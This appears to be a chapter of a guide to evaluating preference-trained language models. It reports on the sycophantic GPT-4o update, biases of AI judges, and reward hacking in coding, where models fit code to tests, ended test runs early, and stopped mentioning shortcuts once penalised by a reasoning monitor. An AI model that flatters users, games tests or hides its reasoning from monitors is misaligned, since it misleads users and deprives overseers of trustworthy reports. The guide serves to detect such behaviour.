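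Displacement is often harmless to customers because a good paraphrase may become more likely instead, and Razin and colleagues note that DPO regularly improves general assistants. The danger is greater in mathematics and programming, where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. A working repair to the discount function may differ from a broken one by only a few tokens, so the company should record the average log probability of its chosen repairs during training. It should also do this on held-out pairs, since *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall on test data. If the average drops, the company can run the tests on new repairs to see whether the drop did any harm.

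### Thumbs-up clicks and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its May 2025 account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

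One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. The account doesn't measure how much the ratings contributed, so it supports calling them a contributing cause but doesn't show that they were the only one.

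An extra reward can reverse the main reward's ranking of two replies. Suppose the main reward gives 2.0 to a reply that truthfully refuses a refund and 1.5 to one that encourages the customer to expect it. A click-based reward gives them 0.2 and 0.9. The truthful reply has the higher total only while the click-based reward's weight is below 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. A developer who raises the weight past that point trains the model to encourage false hopes, even though the main reward hasn't changed.

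OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. That comparison relied on user approval, as the new reward did, so it was poorly suited to catching flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update anyway. Afterwards it said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics look good.

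OpenAI withdrew the update and restored the earlier model, but it published no experiment testing whether a lower weight on clicks would have been enough. The invoicing company can test for flattery before it uses its click log. It could ask the model to calculate the tax on 200 invoices, then ask again with a customer's wrong figure in the question: "I make it €21. That's right, isn't it?" If accuracy falls only in the second version after training with clicks, the clicks have made the model too agreeable.

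### What an AI judge favours besides quality

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues measured three biases in 2023, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*:

- **Position.** GPT-4 gave the same verdict on 65% of pairs after the answers changed places, and favoured whichever came first on 30%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75%.
- **Length.** The researchers padded answers with reworded copies of their own lists. GPT-4 preferred the padded version about 9% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 did so about 91% of the time.
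- **Own style.** GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. The researchers considered their data too limited to prove that this was favouritism.

These figures don't describe current judges because the ones tested are old. A judge's size also matters. In their comparison of human and AI feedback, Lee and colleagues found that their largest judge chose the same position after the order was swapped on 18% of pairs, and their smallest on 56%.

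Randomising the order and taking several votes correct a judge's bias towards the first answer. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of content 30% of the time and otherwise picks the better one. With random order, the better answer gets 85% of the votes, and a majority of 32 votes will almost always favour it. But if the judge favours long answers, changing the order makes no difference, and the judge can make the same mistake in all 32 votes.

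Agreement between a judge's own votes is no evidence that the judge is right. The judge that labelled Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic summaries matched its own majority in 88% of votes. To validate the separate judge that scored their finished models, the researchers compared it with two people, both authors of the study.

| Who agreed with whom | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
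| The judge and the first person | 72% | 78% |
| The judge and the second person | 76% | 66% |
| The judge and a second AI judge | 84% | 66% |

The judge agreed with each person about as often as the people agreed with each other. The human comparisons cover only 50 pairs per task, so their margins of error are around 12 points. On summaries, the two people agreed only slightly more often than chance, so a judge that perfectly imitated one reader would still often disagree with another.

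A developer can statistically correct the win rate for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fitted a model that predicts the judge's choice partly from the difference in length, then calculated what the win rate would be if that difference were zero. The correction raised the test's rank correlation with people's votes on a public comparison site from 0.94 to 0.98. Style is harder to correct for. It helps to choose an evaluation judge from a different model family than both the training judge and the policy, but judges from different families can favor the same styles.

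### Programs written to satisfy the tests

A policy can pass automatic tests without doing the task, for instance by recognising the tests' inputs and returning the expected results. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (OpenAI, March 2025) reports that a reasoning model learned such shortcuts while training on programming tasks. Some of the programs it wrote ended the test run early in a way that counted as success.

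The researchers had another model look for these shortcuts. It caught 95% of the most common kinds when it could read the policy's written reasoning, but 60% when it saw only the policy's actions. They then tried penalising reasoning that mentioned a shortcut. With enough of this training, the policy still took shortcuts but stopped writing about them. A developer who uses written reasoning to detect cheating should therefore not base the reward on that reasoning.

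Anthropic reported a similar fault in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote code to fit the particular tests it was given. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), this behaviour was 67% less frequent on average in Opus 4 and 69% in Sonnet 4. Anthropic had improved its training tasks, instructions and monitoring together, so the figures don't show which change helped most.

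The easiest check is a second set of tests that the policy never trains on. If 92% of repairs pass the training tests and 70% pass the hidden ones, the 22-point difference comes from repairs that are wrong in ways the training tests miss. Some of these will be mistakes rather than cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolates cheating by changing tests so that they contradict the written task. A program that follows the instructions must then fail, so any pass means the model followed the tests instead of the instructions. The company could write a few such tasks for evaluation, but it should never reward a pass on them.

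### When the training score keeps rising and quality falls

A signal that is accurate enough at the start of training can still reward the wrong thing later. Over-optimization is the stage when the training score keeps improving while independently measured quality gets worse. Early on, the policy may increase its reward most easily by writing better answers. Once it has made those improvements, exploiting the signal's errors may be easier.

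In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a reward model's scores diverge from the judgments it was trained to predict. Collecting human judgments throughout every run would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then trained policies against a smaller model and scored them with the large one. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

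If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the large model's score under reinforcement learning, measured from its starting value, followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty weight. The score peaks when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. If α were 1 and β were 0.5, the peak would be at $d \approx 2.7$, a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats. At about 55 nats, the policy would score no better than it did at the start.

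Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak. A KL penalty didn't improve the score at a given distance in these experiments, so its effect resembled early stopping. The researchers cautioned that this finding might depend on their settings. The fitted constants also vary between setups, so a KL value that is safe in one project may not be safe in another.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) gives a recent example with DPO. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers about companies' financial filings, using a version of DPO that includes an SFT term. The gap in implied reward between the chosen and rejected answers kept growing in all eight runs. Yuan also compared accuracy on three tasks before and after training.

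| Task | Preference pairs for this task | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extract three details from a filing | None | −0.55 points |
| Write a structured tool call | 171 | −3.5 points |
| Give a one-label category | None | −30 points |

Most of the pairs rewarded long analytical prose, which may explain why performance fell most on the task requiring a single label. The SFT term kept the chosen answers' probability almost steady, so at least 96% of the growing gap between chosen and rejected answers came from making rejected answers less likely. The study had no run without the SFT term and can't show which part of training did the damage. Most of the decline on the label task happened while the gap was between 1 and 3. The gap kept growing to about 7, so a developer watching only that number would have had no reason to stop.

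### Checking one training run

The invoicing company could check a run as follows.

1. **Hold out a signal of a different kind.** If an AI judge supplies the reward, employees should label a sample of replies. If tests supply it, the company should use hidden tests and have an engineer review some repairs. It should also include skills that the training data doesn't cover, because the worst damage in Yuan's study was on one of those. The company needs two sets of these questions, one to choose the best version of the model and another to score it at the end. The highest score among many versions is partly luck.

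2. **Compare win rates at equal length.** Suppose the new model wins 60% of 500 comparisons with the old one, but only 51% of the 150 in which the answers differ in length by less than a tenth. Length may account for most of the apparent gain. With 150 comparisons the margin of error is about eight points, so the company should collect more before deciding. Extra length is sometimes useful, which is a question for the people who read the replies.

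3. **Read a random sample.** If 3% of replies promise an impossible refund, 100 randomly chosen replies have a 95% chance of containing at least one, and 50 have a 78% chance. The sample must be random, because replies with very high or low scores aren't typical. Readers shouldn't see the scores before they judge.

4. **Track KL divergence and pass@k.** The company can estimate the divergence from a sample of the policy's own replies. A sudden rise is a reason to run the other checks early. For repairs, falling pass@k alongside rising single-attempt accuracy means that the model is losing some of its range. The numerical precision must stay the same throughout. Yuan's gap of about 7 was only about 3 when measured with more precise numbers.

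5. **Set the stopping rule beforehand.** The company might test the model every 50 updates and stop if the held-out score is more than four points below its best at two tests in a row. Requiring two makes it less likely that a chance dip will end the run. It then keeps the version with the best held-out score, which may not be the last.

Someone should read the failed answers before acting on an alarm. Partway through Yuan's training, accuracy on the extraction task appeared to drop to 61.6%. The model had started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", and accuracy was 98.8% when the scoring program accepted both forms.

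A test that finds no harm should be read with the same care, because a small test can miss a serious loss. Like Elcock and colleagues, Yuan decided in advance to count a task as unharmed only if the data ruled out a change of five points or more. Extraction met this standard. Tool calls lost only 3.5 points on average, but the data didn't rule out a change of five points or more.
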